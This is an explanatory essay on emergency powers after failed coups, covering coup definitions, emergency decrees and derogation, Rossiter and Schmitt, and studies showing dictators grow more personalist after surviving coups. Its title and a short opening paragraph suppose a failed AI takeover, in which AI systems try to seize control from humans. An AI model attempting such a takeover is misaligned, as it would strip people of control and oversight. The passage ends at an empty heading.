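# Emergency powers after failed coups, and after a failed AI takeover

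## What a failed coup is and what can follow it

A failed coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the sitting leader, in which the attackers fail to hold power. A government that survives one has to restore order, and many declare a state of emergency, issue decrees, and arrest or dismiss the people they suspect. These measures partly answer a real threat, but they also give the incumbent (the leader or government in office when the attempt begins) powers that a parliament or a court would refuse in ordinary times. Some incumbents then use those powers against people who had nothing to do with the coup. Critics have accused Turkey's government of this since the attempt of July 2016.

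The same difficulty could follow a failed AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems try to seize control from humans but people detect and defeat the attempt. Whoever defeated it could ask for lasting control over AI, or over much else, arguing that another attempt might come.

### Which events count

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. Most scholars now use this definition, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

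The definition excludes legal political pressure, such as a Thai general's advice to his prime minister to step down during the mass protests of 2008. It also excludes removal by a foreign power, as when Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 does count, because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA. The perpetrators need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win over enough of the army. An attempt also counts if nobody dies, which is true of most coup attempts.

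Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, and as failed otherwise. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for three days, so their coup failed. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is "somewhat arbitrary". The main alternative was to ask whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but researchers would then have to know what the plotters wanted. Plotters almost always claim to want democracy, and some may mean it. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005, for example, held elections and barred members of the military from standing. With the seven-day rule, anyone can at least check the result. When an attempt took place in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne listed it at once on the dataset's current page, which they still maintain, and promised to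 code its outcome within a week. But "failed" is still a broad label that covers both a mutinous unit that surrenders within hours and a junta that governs for six days, and the danger that remains afterwards may differ a great deal between the two.

Three other kinds of event look like failed coups and are not.

An alleged plot is a conspiracy that a government says it stopped before anyone acted. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. Powell and Thyne leave such cases out because large news organisations often miss them and because governments have a reason to invent them. They cite an earlier scholar, Kebschull, who wrote that a plot may be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that serves as grounds for emergency rule. When they checked the coups listed in fourteen earlier sources, they found 167 entries that involved no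 open challenge to the executive, most of them plots and rumours.

An assassination attempt counts as a coup attempt only if there is evidence of a wider conspiracy and of an effort to take over the government. The killing of Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 qualifies, but the killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana in 1994 does not, because Powell and Thyne attribute it to people outside the government.

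A self-coup here means an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to keep or extend power. The standard case is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. In *Autocoups Redefined*, Zhu (2024) objects that most definitions focus on the powers a leader takes from other institutions, and argues that staying in office past the legal term is a surer sign. Fujimori eventually did both. A self-coup can also follow a failed coup, and a government under attack may plausibly say it needs several of the measures Fujimori used (decrees, suspended rights, a parliament that cannot meet).

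### The tools of emergency rule

A state of emergency is a declared legal condition that temporarily shifts power to the executive and limits some rights. An emergency decree is a rule with the force of law that the executive issues without parliament passing it first. Declaring a state of emergency does not necessarily give the executive the power to issue decrees. In February 2006, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo of the Philippines proclaimed a national emergency, while her officials spoke of rebels trying to bring down the government. Police arrested a protester without a warrant, held him for seven hours and released him for lack of evidence. They also searched a newspaper's offices at one in the morning. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the president could declare the emergency and call out the armed forces to suppress lawless violence, but could not issue decrees on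 that basis. It also held that she could not take over private businesses unless Congress first passed a law allowing it.

Derogation is the international counterpart of this step. A state gives formal notice that it is suspending some of the rights it guaranteed by treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits this in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but a few rights, including freedom from torture, stay in force whatever the state declares.

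A purge is the removal, arrest or killing of officials for suspected disloyalty. A prosecution requires evidence of an act, while a purge can be based on membership, friendship or reputation. After a failed coup, purges and prosecutions easily become mixed. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, argue that a failed attempt exposes a leader's real opponents, makes dismissing them look legitimate, and gives the leader a pretext for removing others who took no part.

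A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Similarly, under the Philippine constitution, emergency powers that Congress lends the president lapse when Congress next adjourns, or sooner if it withdraws them. Without such a clause, powers accumulate. A U.S. Senate print from the 93rd Congress (1973–74) counted at least 470 significant emergency statutes with no time limit, and found that these laws gave Congress no means of ending the "temporary" emergencies that had triggered them.

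### Elected leaders and dictators need different measures

Researchers use the concept of executive aggrandizement to study whether a leader came out of a crisis stronger. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo coined the term for elected executives in democracies who weaken the checks on their power one by one. *Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (Laebens 2023) narrowed the definition. The leader must attack, at roughly the same time, both the institutions that can restrain the executive between elections (courts, parliament, auditors) and the conditions that let voters and the opposition remove the leader (a free press, an independent election authority). The leader must also do this without suspending democratic institutions outright, which would be a self-coup. Laebens found 26 cases between 1989 and 2019. The incumbent brought down democracy in only a minority of them and was eventually out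 of office in most, so an attempt at aggrandizement can fail.

Personalism is the degree to which a dictator, rather than the ruling group around him, controls the security forces, the party and appointments. A general who rules through a junta becomes more personalist when he puts his brother in charge of the presidential guard, even though there was no independent court or free election for him to weaken. An elected president who packs the constitutional court has aggrandized her power, even though her party may still be able to replace her.

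A finding that dictators grow more personalist after surviving a coup therefore can't be applied to elected presidents, who face different kinds of obstacles and may have to win an election the following year. The two concepts do overlap, since Laebens counts the personalization of power among the methods an aggrandizing leader may use. A country whose democracy breaks down also moves from the set of democracies to the set of dictatorships, so researchers need to specify which years a claim about it covers.

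### Why the danger is hard to judge

A government that has just survived a coup may be right to fear another. By Powell and colleagues' dates, a successful coup followed a failed one within two months in Ghana in 1979 and in Bolivia in 1981. Two cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show that an official who asks for a few weeks of unusual power is not necessarily lying. Some conspirators may still command troops, and others may work in the ministry that is supposed to investigate them. A government that waits for proof that would satisfy a court may act too late.

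The incumbent is the best-informed judge of the danger, since the intelligence services report to him and much of what they know is secret. But he also has a reason to exaggerate it, because the larger the threat appears, the more power he can ask for and the more rivals he can remove. Outsiders can discount what he tells them, but they cannot easily get better information.

The fact that a coup was attempted is normally public knowledge, because an overt attempt leaves witnesses. But when the government says who else was involved, its word is no better than it would be about an alleged plot, and it has the same motive to exaggerate. The attempt itself may well justify a curfew and the arrest of the officers who led it, but to justify dismissing a judge five hundred kilometres away, the government needs evidence about that judge.

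### Two positions on emergency power

In *Constitutional dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied emergency government in the United States, Britain, France and the German republic of 1919–1933, and concluded that democracies need it. He held that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake. In his view, such a dictatorship is constitutional if it concentrates power and loosens legal limits only temporarily, in order to restore the order that existed before. He knew that it might not end, so he drew up eleven rules to prevent that. Among other things, they say that the people who will hold the power should not decide when it begins or ends, and that nobody should start it without providing for its termination. A reviewer in The Spectator (1948) thought the word "dictatorship" needlessly alarming, arguing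 that a government with very wide discretion stays democratic as long as it remains responsible. William Quirk, who introduced a later edition, doubted that governments still return quickly to normal after a crisis.

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German jurist who joined the Nazi side in 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, denied that such rules could work. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", where the exception is a crisis so severe that the ordinary legal order has to give way. Schmitt argued that legal rules presuppose a more or less normal situation, because no rule can govern chaos. Nobody can foresee what an extreme emergency will look like or list in advance the measures it will require, so a constitution can at most name the person who will act. In his view, whoever can suspend the law and decide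 when life is normal again stands above the law, whatever the constitution says about checks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Carl Schmitt* replies that a constitution can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on the means of fighting it. It adds that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the whole of the law, and it would be odd to conclude that those countries have no legal order.

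Schmitt himself used the term "commissarial dictator" for what Rossiter later defended. Like the dictators of the Roman republic, a commissarial dictator holds delegated power for a limited time in order to save the existing constitution, while a sovereign dictator uses the crisis to make a new one. So Schmitt and Rossiter disagree less about whether emergency power can be temporary than about what keeps it temporary. The Philippine ruling is a small piece of evidence for Rossiter's side. The judges let the president alone declare a national emergency, but did not let her decide whether it justified taking over a business, or when the grounds for a takeover had ceased. They divided what Schmitt treated as a single decision and gave parts of it to Congress. But they ruled after the president had already lifted the proclamation, and a court's order to a president who still has troops in the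 streets would be a much harder test.

George Schwab's introduction to *Political Theology* lists three things that Schmitt wanted to know about any state: who may decide that an exception exists, who chooses the measures, and who may conclude that order has returned. They are good questions even for a reader who rejects his answers. A failed coup calls for two more, because it gives the incumbent both a motive to remove rivals and an advantage in describing the threat. Put in the order in which events usually raise them, the five are:

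1. Who declares the emergency, and does anyone outside the executive have to agree?
2. What does the government do under it, and to whom? In particular, do the measures fall on people with a known part in the attempt or on a much wider group?
3. Who loses power? The losers may be the plotters, but they may also be judges, members of parliament, army commanders or rivals inside the ruling party.
4. Who reviews the measures, with what access to the evidence, and can the reviewer reverse them while they still matter?
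5. When does it end, who decides that, and do the dismissals and decrees end with it?

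## Why surviving a coup tends to strengthen a ruler

A dictator who survives a coup attempt tends to have more personal power two years later than he had before it. This may be surprising, because armed people close to him have just decided that he was weak enough to remove, and he might have to bargain with whoever is left. Political scientists have compared the aftermaths of well over a hundred failed coups. Anyone judging a government's response can start from their results before learning about the particular country, though nearly all of the results concern dictatorships.

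### What people learn from a failed attempt

Most dictators govern with a group of officers, ministers and party leaders who stand to lose if one man makes every decision. Their last resort against him is a coup. As long as he believes they could carry one out, he has reason not to set up a private guard or promote only his relatives, because they would notice and might move against him. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, who report many of their tests in the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, argue that a failed coup removes this threat for a while because of what people learn from it. The Algerian attempt of December 1967 illustrates this. Houari Boumédiène ruled Algeria through a Council of the Revolution, in which a faction of former guerrilla commanders under Colonel Tahar Zbiri had become stronger than his own. Zbiri sent tank battalions towards Algiers, but loyal gendarmes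 and air force units stopped them.

A failed coup shows the ruler that there is a threat inside his own regime, and that his efforts to keep insiders content or afraid did not work. He has strong reason to act on this because being forced from office is dangerous. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) cites figures by the political scientist Michael Miller showing that 2 per cent of leaders who left office in a regular way faced prison or death within a year, compared with almost 37 per cent of those who left irregularly.

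A ruler who survives a coup also learns who is disloyal. Everyone around a dictator professes loyalty, out of greed or fear, so he normally can't tell his supporters from his enemies. During a coup attempt, commanders have to choose whether to move their troops against him, keep them in barracks, or fight for him. After Zbiri's coup against Boumédiène failed, Zbiri and his collaborators had to go into hiding, and Boumédiène purged several other former guerrilla leaders. The remaining opponents lose their leaders and organisation, and a ruler on full alert is hard to surprise again.

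Insiders who stayed out of the plot learn that they would have lost their posts to Zbiri's faction if he had won. They may accept measures that reduce their influence, because the same measures protect them from the next attempt and they would rather have a lesser place in the inner circle than lose it entirely. After a purge the circle is smaller, which gives each of them more reason to fear being removed next.

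A failed coup sometimes shows everyone that the ruler is stronger than they had thought, and potential plotters lower their estimate of their chances. Timoneda and colleagues claim this only for coups that other troops openly defeated. Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues note in *The Morning After* (The Journal of Politics, 2022) that many attempts fail by chance, for reasons such as bad weather or a poor network connection. Such a failure is weak evidence of who would win next time.

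The ruler's advantage is temporary, so he has a reason to make it permanent quickly. Boumédiène dissolved the army's general staff and put the armed forces under his own command. Within days he controlled appointments to high office in the council, the army and the ruling party. But he had already stopped convening the council in June 1967, and four days before the tanks moved he had reassigned or dismissed five of its members. Zbiri was trying to stop a power grab that was already under way. Any statistical study of failed coups therefore has to show that the attempt changed the outcome, and did not just occur during a process that would have continued without it.

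### How much personal power grows

Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They used an earlier measure of personalism by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, who scored each dictator on eight items. Four concern the security forces: whether he personally controls the security apparatus, has created an armed unit loyal only to him, promotes officers for loyalty, and has officers arrested or killed without trial. The other four concern civilian power: whether he controls appointments to high office, has created a party to support him, chooses its executive committee, and faces a committee that merely approves his decisions (or no committee at all). A statistical model combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

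For scale, Vladimir Putin's score rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the 2000s, a decade in which he faced no failed coup. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and his deputy Saddam Hussein survived a coup attempt in June 1973, and the score rose from 0.521 to 0.782 within a year.

The study drew its failed coups from two datasets. Powell and Thyne's has 139 in the sample, and the newer Colpus has 176. The average dictator's score rose by 0.06 in a year when he survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without one. The study then compared each ruler's scores in the three years before and the three years after an attempt, controlling for military spending, oil income, national income and growth. In all ten versions of this comparison, the score was higher after the failed coup, by between 0.065 and 0.136. In a related model, the predicted score falls slightly in the years before the attempt,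 then rises from 0.366 to 0.497 within 24 months, an increase of more than a third.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the coup attempt, so Timoneda and colleagues also used a method called synthetic control. It compares the rulers who survived a coup with a weighted average of other rulers. The weights (say, half for ruler A, three tenths for ruler B and a fifth for ruler C) are chosen so that the average score follows the survivors' score as closely as possible before the attempt. After the attempt, this average is an estimate of what the survivors' score would have been without it, and the gap between the two is the estimated effect. The survivors were 23 rulers who faced a failed coup with no successful one within three years on either side. The comparison pool was 39 rulers who had suffered a successful coup but never a failed one, each assigned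 an imaginary failed coup in the middle of his rule. Twelve months after the attempt, the gap was 0.06.

That is less than half of the predicted rise of 0.131, but the two figures hardly conflict, because the first covers 12 months and the second covers 24. Spread evenly, the predicted rise would be about 0.065 a year. The prediction also draws on a wider set of rulers and includes any growth in personal power that would have happened without the failed coup, which the comparison with the synthetic twin removes. The 0.06 rise in the first year is therefore the better estimate of what a failed coup adds.

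Every ruler in the comparison group eventually fell to a coup. Timoneda and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that chance plays a large part in whether a coup succeeds, so the rulers who fell and those who survived were probably much alike beforehand. But if rulers who defeat coups are on average more capable or better protected, they might have accumulated more power anyway, and the difference between the two groups would overstate the effect of surviving a coup.

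The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* tests more directly for the Algerian problem, that a power grab may provoke the coup. If this were the usual order of events, scores would already be rising before the attempt. Scores were 0.066 higher a year after a failed coup, while the corresponding estimate for the year before was 0.024 and could easily have been zero. That is reassuring, but the coders scored each dictator only once a year, on 1 January, so they could not have caught a grab that began in June and provoked a coup in December.

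The long-run results are weaker. When Timoneda and colleagues included all years, rather than only the three on either side of a coup, and added the control variables, the estimated effect shrank to between 0.04 and 0.06 and was never statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. One plausible reason is that other dictators catch up. In most of these models, personalism rises with time in office regardless of coups, so a failed coup may largely speed up a concentration of power that many rulers would have achieved more slowly. The data are also poorly suited to showing a reversal, because once coders record a military purge, they normally keep it on the leader's record for the rest of his rule unless they read that he has changed how he deals with the army.

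### Where the power goes

Timoneda and colleagues expected the growth to be greatest in the security forces, since serving members of those forces take part in more than 96 per cent of coup attempts. The combined score for the four security items did rise clearly. It also rose when they left out purges, which matters because a purge is an almost automatic response to a coup and could have produced the whole result by itself. For the four civilian and party items together, they found no statistically significant change. The appendix also reports each item separately:

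| What the ruler does | Change after a failed coup, Powell and Thyne's list | Change after a failed coup, Colpus list |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty (scored 0 to 2) | 0.160, significant at 1% | 0.235, significant at 1% |
| Purges the military | 0.076, significant at 5% | 0.160, significant at 5% |
| Controls appointments to high office | 0.124, significant at 5% | 0.099, significant at 5% |
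| Creates a new party | 0.066, significant at 10% | 0.072, significant at 10% |
| Creates a paramilitary force | 0.037, not significant | 0.067, significant at 10% |
| Personally controls the security apparatus | 0.098, not significant | 0.087, not significant |
| Has a party committee that only approves | 0.057, not significant | 0.016, not significant |
| Chooses the party's executive committee | −0.002, not significant | −0.031, not significant |

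For a yes-or-no item, an estimate of 0.124 means that a yes was about 12 percentage points more likely. Loyalty promotions are the strongest outcome according to the appendix, but that item is scored from 0 to 2, so the size of its estimate isn't comparable with the others. Appointments to high office are the exception to the null result on the civilian side. This exception matters because a ruler who chooses every minister and governor has little need to take over the party's committee as well.

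### Whether any attack would do

A simpler explanation for all of this might be that a ruler needs an excuse and any dramatic attack will provide one. Timoneda and colleagues reasoned that, if so, personalism should also jump after failed assassination attempts and after civil wars begin.

They expected no jump in personalism after an assassination attempt, because such an attempt takes few people, often outsiders, and the ruler learns little from it about his own generals. He usually survives by luck, which is no evidence of his strength. And since the assassin wanted to kill only him, his ministers have less reason to fear losing their own positions and rally behind him. A civil war also comes from outside the regime, and it makes the ruler more dependent on his army. The test results matched their predictions. Personalism fell sharply after failed assassination attempts and then rose slowly,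 while after the start of a civil war it dipped a little and recovered.

The difference between coups and assassination attempts is good evidence that not every violent shock strengthens a ruler. It is weaker evidence that information, rather than pretext, explains what happens after coups, because a coup is also a better pretext. A ruler can use a mutiny by two colonels as an excuse to dismiss forty of their colleagues, but can't use an attack by a lone gunman that way. The information argument also implies only that personalism should not rise after an assassination attempt, so it doesn't explain why personalism falls sharply.

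### Purges, repression and rival forces

Bokobza and colleagues followed more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships from 1966 to 2016 and found that dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet in the year after a failed coup. Defence and foreign ministers, vice presidents and deputy prime ministers were at the greatest risk, particularly if they were new or did not belong to the ruler's party. Long-serving ministers with minor portfolios were no more likely to be replaced than in other years.

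The people a ruler targets after a failed coup are the ones he fears, and they may not have taken part in it. In Benin, Captain Janvier Assogba led a failed attempt against Mathieu Kérékou in January 1975. In June soldiers shot the popular interior minister, Michel Aikpé, supposedly for having an affair with Kérékou's wife. Historians say Kérékou actually feared the faction of officers behind Aikpé.

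Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023) independently checked the cabinet findings in *Replication of The Morning After*. They reran the analysis with different software and several other statistical models, and reached the same conclusions. The effect was not statistically significant in one version, which combined all the original controls with new ones for the ruler's existing protections against coups. In another version, which relied less on comparing each country with itself, cabinet turnover also rose during nonviolent protest campaigns and wars between states. Oswald and colleagues attributed this to lasting differences between countries that the model no longer removed.

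In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga collected data on army purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. Koga argues that both failed and successful coups leave the elite temporarily unable to organise against the ruler, who uses the opening to purge. Timoneda and colleagues make a similar argument, but only about failed coups.

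Purges seem to help rulers stay in power. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, found that the more severely an authoritarian leader punished people after a failed coup, the longer he stayed in office. Larger military budgets did not have this effect. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a ruler who is already secure can carry out a harsher purge than one who depends on the officers he would like to arrest.

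Many rulers also build up armed units outside the regular army, such as presidential guards and militias, so that no single force can take the capital unopposed. Researchers call this counterbalancing. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that it makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, according to Hamilton College, where she taught. But starting to counterbalance is dangerous because regular officers resent the competition. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, argues that dictators get around this danger by waiting for a coup to fail. Compared with dictatorships that had no failed coup over the same period, Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing after failed coups.

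The evidence on repression of the wider population is less consistent. Curtice and Arnon (2020) found more repression after failed coups, including killings, torture and milder forms. But Dahl and Gleditsch cite work by Lachapelle and by Bennett and colleagues, who found that repression and corruption increase and courts weaken mainly after successful coups. A ruler can take control of the officer corps without treating ordinary citizens any worse, so a judge should not infer one from the other.

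### Whether a failed coup can open a dictatorship

Some researchers have argued that failed coups can push a dictatorship towards democracy. Thyne and Powell (2016) reasoned that a ruler who has barely survived a coup knows that people inside his own regime want to remove him. He can wait for the next attempt, or call an election and hope to win it or at least survive losing. Using data on authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008, they found that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance of democratization in a given year. The chance was still low, and they conceded that bad outcomes were far more common.

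Powell later came to doubt this result. He and two co-authors re-examined the 13 transitions behind it. They found that a successful coup had also taken place shortly before six of them, including Portugal's. In five others the ruler had left some other way. Assassins killed Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, for example, and parliament removed Alberto Fujimori in Peru. The remaining two were in Zambia and Madagascar. In Madagascar the president had apparently already begun the transition, and later reports suggested that the attackers did not belong to the state, in which case the attack was not a coup attempt. Powell and his co-authors also noticed that datasets record a transition when it is complete, often years after someone decided on it, so a coup that was meant to stop a transition can look like its cause.

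They themselves think that a failed coup reinforces whatever the leader was already doing. The chance to remove exposed opponents helps a reformer as much as it helps an autocrat. An election after a failed coup is not necessarily a sign of reform. They argue that Kenya's election after the 1982 attempt may have been a deliberate way of reducing opposition within the government.

By contrast, Timoneda and colleagues claim that a failed coup usually changes the course of events. On average, personalism was flat or falling before the attempts they studied and rose afterwards, which supports their claim. They also say that it rose whether it had been low or high before the coup, although they did not print those results. But a low score can still be rising, and a ruler may have been planning a power grab for months before it showed in the data. If Powell and colleagues are right, a judge can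 learn a lot from what the government was doing in the year before the coup, but a good record is less reassuring if a failed coup can turn a relatively collegial regime into a personal one.

Dahl and Gleditsch attribute the different outcomes to what people outside the regime are doing. They looked for nonviolent campaigns to change the regime, with more than 1,000 participants, in a global sample from 1950 to 2019. They measured democracy on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and assumed that the influence of both coups and campaigns halves every two years. In dictatorships, a campaign without a coup moved a country about 1.1 points towards democracy in the year of the event. Adding their estimates together gives about 2.3 points for a campaign combined with a failed coup. A failed coup without a campaign made no measurable difference in either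 direction.

Dahl and Gleditsch argue that protest makes repression risky. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd can't be sure they will obey, especially just after a mutiny. He may also want the crowd's support against his own generals. Zambia fits this explanation. Cuts to food subsidies had set off protests across the country, and by 29 June 1990 the security forces had killed nearly 30 protesters and arrested more than 500. Part of the army announced a coup the next morning. It failed, but President Kenneth Kaunda then allowed multiparty elections and lost them. The combined effect of protest and a failed coup is less certain than the effect of protest alone, because coups and protest campaigns seldom coincide. When Dahl and Gleditsch assumed that a coup's effect lasts for a fixed period instead of fading gradually, they found an extra effect from failed coups only when that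 period was one year.

Their finding that a failed coup alone has no systematic effect is compatible with the evidence on personalism, because the two scores measure different things. When a dictator takes personal control of the army, his country's Polity score may not change if the country already lacked competitive elections. An average effect of about zero can also hide large changes in individual countries. After a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea in 1969, President Nguema suspended the constitution and ruled by decree, and the country's Polity score fell from 2 to −7.

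Researchers disagree about whether a failed coup weakens or strengthens a ruler. Dahl and Gleditsch think it leaves him weak, because he often can't tell who sympathised with the plot and may provoke another if he purges too widely. Timoneda and colleagues think he ends up with better information and fewer capable enemies. The outcome probably depends on how the coup failed. If loyal units fought in the open, he knows whom to trust, but if the plotters gave up after a few hours because their allies never arrived, he may not know who those allies were.

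### Elected governments

About three quarters of coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships, and so did almost everything described above. The personalism scores and cabinet data do not cover democracies. Easton and Siverson included democratic leaders and found that purges gained them no extra time in office. Dahl and Gleditsch repeated their own analysis with democracies included and again found no systematic effect from failed coups without protest, but they did not report a separate result for democracies.

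A judge dealing with an elected government that has just survived a coup can therefore use these studies to identify warning signs, such as promotions for loyalty, direct control of senior appointments and new armed units. However, she cannot rely on their probabilities, because courts, voters and a legal opposition may still constrain an elected leader. Whether they do depends heavily on what the emergency law allows.

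## Declaring the emergency

About nine in ten national constitutions have rules for declaring a state of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014. After a failed coup, these rules determine whether the incumbent can give himself extra powers or must ask someone else for them.

### What an emergency clause has to settle

Whoever drafts an emergency clause has to choose who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, who must approve it, how long it lasts, which powers follow and which rights the government must leave alone. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an Indicator of Emergency Powers to compare these choices across countries, and introduced it in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018). A later book chapter with the same title covers 351 constitutions, some of them no longer in force. The indicator is the average of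 six elements, each scored from 0 (tight limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits).

| Element | Strictest rule (0) | Most permissive rule (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Parliament or a court | The executive |
| Who approves | Parliament or a court | Nobody |
| Grounds | Only war and natural disaster | Internal security or general danger |
| Dissolving parliament | Not possible during the emergency | Possible |
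| Suspending rights | No rights | All rights |
| Censorship, and expropriation without due compensation | Neither | Both |

The top three rows measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, and the other three measure what powers the executive gains from one. Suppose a president can declare an emergency alone, needs nobody's approval and may cite internal security as the reason. He can then suspend some rights (which scores two thirds), but he can't dissolve parliament, censor the press or expropriate property. His constitution scores 3.67 out of 6, or 0.61. If parliament had to declare and approve the emergency, the score would fall to 0.28, all else equal.

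Ghana's 1957 independence constitution scored 0.14. The executive could not declare an emergency alone, and the text closely defined the grounds for an emergency and the power to approve one. The 1969 constitution scored 0.51 because it let the head of government declare an emergency alone, added grounds for doing so and allowed basic rights to be suspended. Hungary's 2011 constitution, among the most permissive of recent years, scored 0.71.

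These scores should be read with care. The index weights its six elements equally only because no accepted theory ranks them, and it covers constitutional text, not ordinary statutes or what governments do. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, possibly because an autocrat can ignore limits that a democratic leader has to obey. Hungary's score is also odd, because *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* places its constitution in a family with "strong legislatures" whose members average only 0.23. Anyone judging a particular country should read its emergency clause.

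Between 1950 and 2017, the share of emergency clauses that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 to 81 per cent, while the share that required someone else's approval rose from 44 to 56 per cent. By 2017, 15 per cent also forbade dissolving parliament during an emergency, which no clause written before 1950 had done. Despite these added checks, the average score has risen over the long run, towards more power for the executive.

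The number of permitted grounds has also grown. A government that has survived a coup would probably cite internal security or general danger. In 2017, 39 per cent of emergency clauses listed internal security and 26 per cent listed general danger, a term that could also cover a long strike. Only 4 per cent listed a threat to the constitutional system, although that describes a coup much better.

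The index leaves out two of the drafter's choices, how long an emergency may last and which rights stay protected during it. The share of surveyed constitutions that set a time limit and required parliament's consent for any extension rose from a little under 19 per cent in 1979 to almost 36 per cent in 2017. The share that protected certain rights even in an emergency rose from about 5 per cent in 1979 to almost 26 per cent in 2010. In most countries, therefore, the constitution does not protect any right absolutely, and that protection has to come from treaties.

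### The international tests

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allow states to depart from their obligations under these treaties during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation (the European text also names war). A state may do this only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must still respect its other duties under international law. It must give notice of what it has suspended and why, and report when the derogation ends. These notices go to the other parties through the UN Secretary-General under the Covenant, and to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe under the Convention. The Covenant also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially, and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social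 origin.

Under both treaties the state may never suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment. The right to life also remains in force, though the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant also forbids suspending a few other rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Neither treaty gives this protection to freedom of the press, freedom of assembly or the general protection against arbitrary arrest, the rights a government hunting for conspirators is most likely to restrict. The state may suspend these only as far as strictly necessary. Each measure must meet that test separately, so a threat that justifies a week's curfew in the capital does not automatically justify closing a newspaper or holding a suspect for a month without a hearing.

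Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967 and derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, citing the danger of a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, required a danger that was actual or imminent, affected the whole nation, threatened the organised life of the community and was plainly too great for ordinary measures. In November 1969, when the officers had governed for two and a half years, it found no such danger and rejected the government's claim of an emergency. A failed coup would usually meet these criteria while the fighting lasts. Afterwards, the government has to show that a danger of the same gravity remains.

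### How often governments break their own rules

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022), Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classed 115 of the 853 emergency declarations they assembled, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. A government could break its constitution by declaring an emergency improperly, violating the rules during it, or extending it past the permitted period. They found that unlawful emergencies were more likely under autocratic governments than under democratic ones. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and a coup attempt often gives a government a reason to silence its opponents, which a flood rarely does.

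Bjørnskov and colleagues found, puzzlingly, that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. In the 2021 working-paper version, which covered 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, they found more unlawful ones in countries with two chambers than in countries with one. They also found more in countries in recession and in those whose constitutions listed more grounds for an emergency.

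One possible explanation is that extra rules give governments more ways to act unlawfully. A government that obtains the lower house's consent but ignores the upper house has broken the law, though it would have acted lawfully if the country had only one chamber. In that case the higher count is weak evidence about whether the second chamber restrains governments. But a longer list of permitted grounds should make the constitution easier to obey, and the countries with longer lists also had more unlawful emergencies, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps countries with a history of abuse require a second approval because they expect more abuse. The result is a correlation and isn't a good reason to abolish an upper house's vote.

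The pandemic reversed one of these patterns. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that in 2020 and 2021 unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency clauses. It is unclear why countries with stronger rule of law did worse. Their courts and lawyers may have exposed more violations, or their governments may have had less practice with emergency law. A pandemic also differs greatly from a mutiny, so the finding on democracies may not apply after a coup. However, both studies suggest that generous clauses do not improve compliance, since governments with more permitted grounds for an emergency, or with wider powers, broke the rules more often.

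Strict clauses have limits too. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that where declaring an emergency was easy, governments declared more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. A government that fears for its survival will presumably accept the trouble of getting a vote. Countries with no emergency clause declared emergencies significantly more often than countries that had one. Governments can also avoid the clause altogether. In *This Time is Different?* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that during the first wave of the pandemic, many governments used executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency, and many used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail media freedom.

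### The Philippines after the coup attempt of 1989

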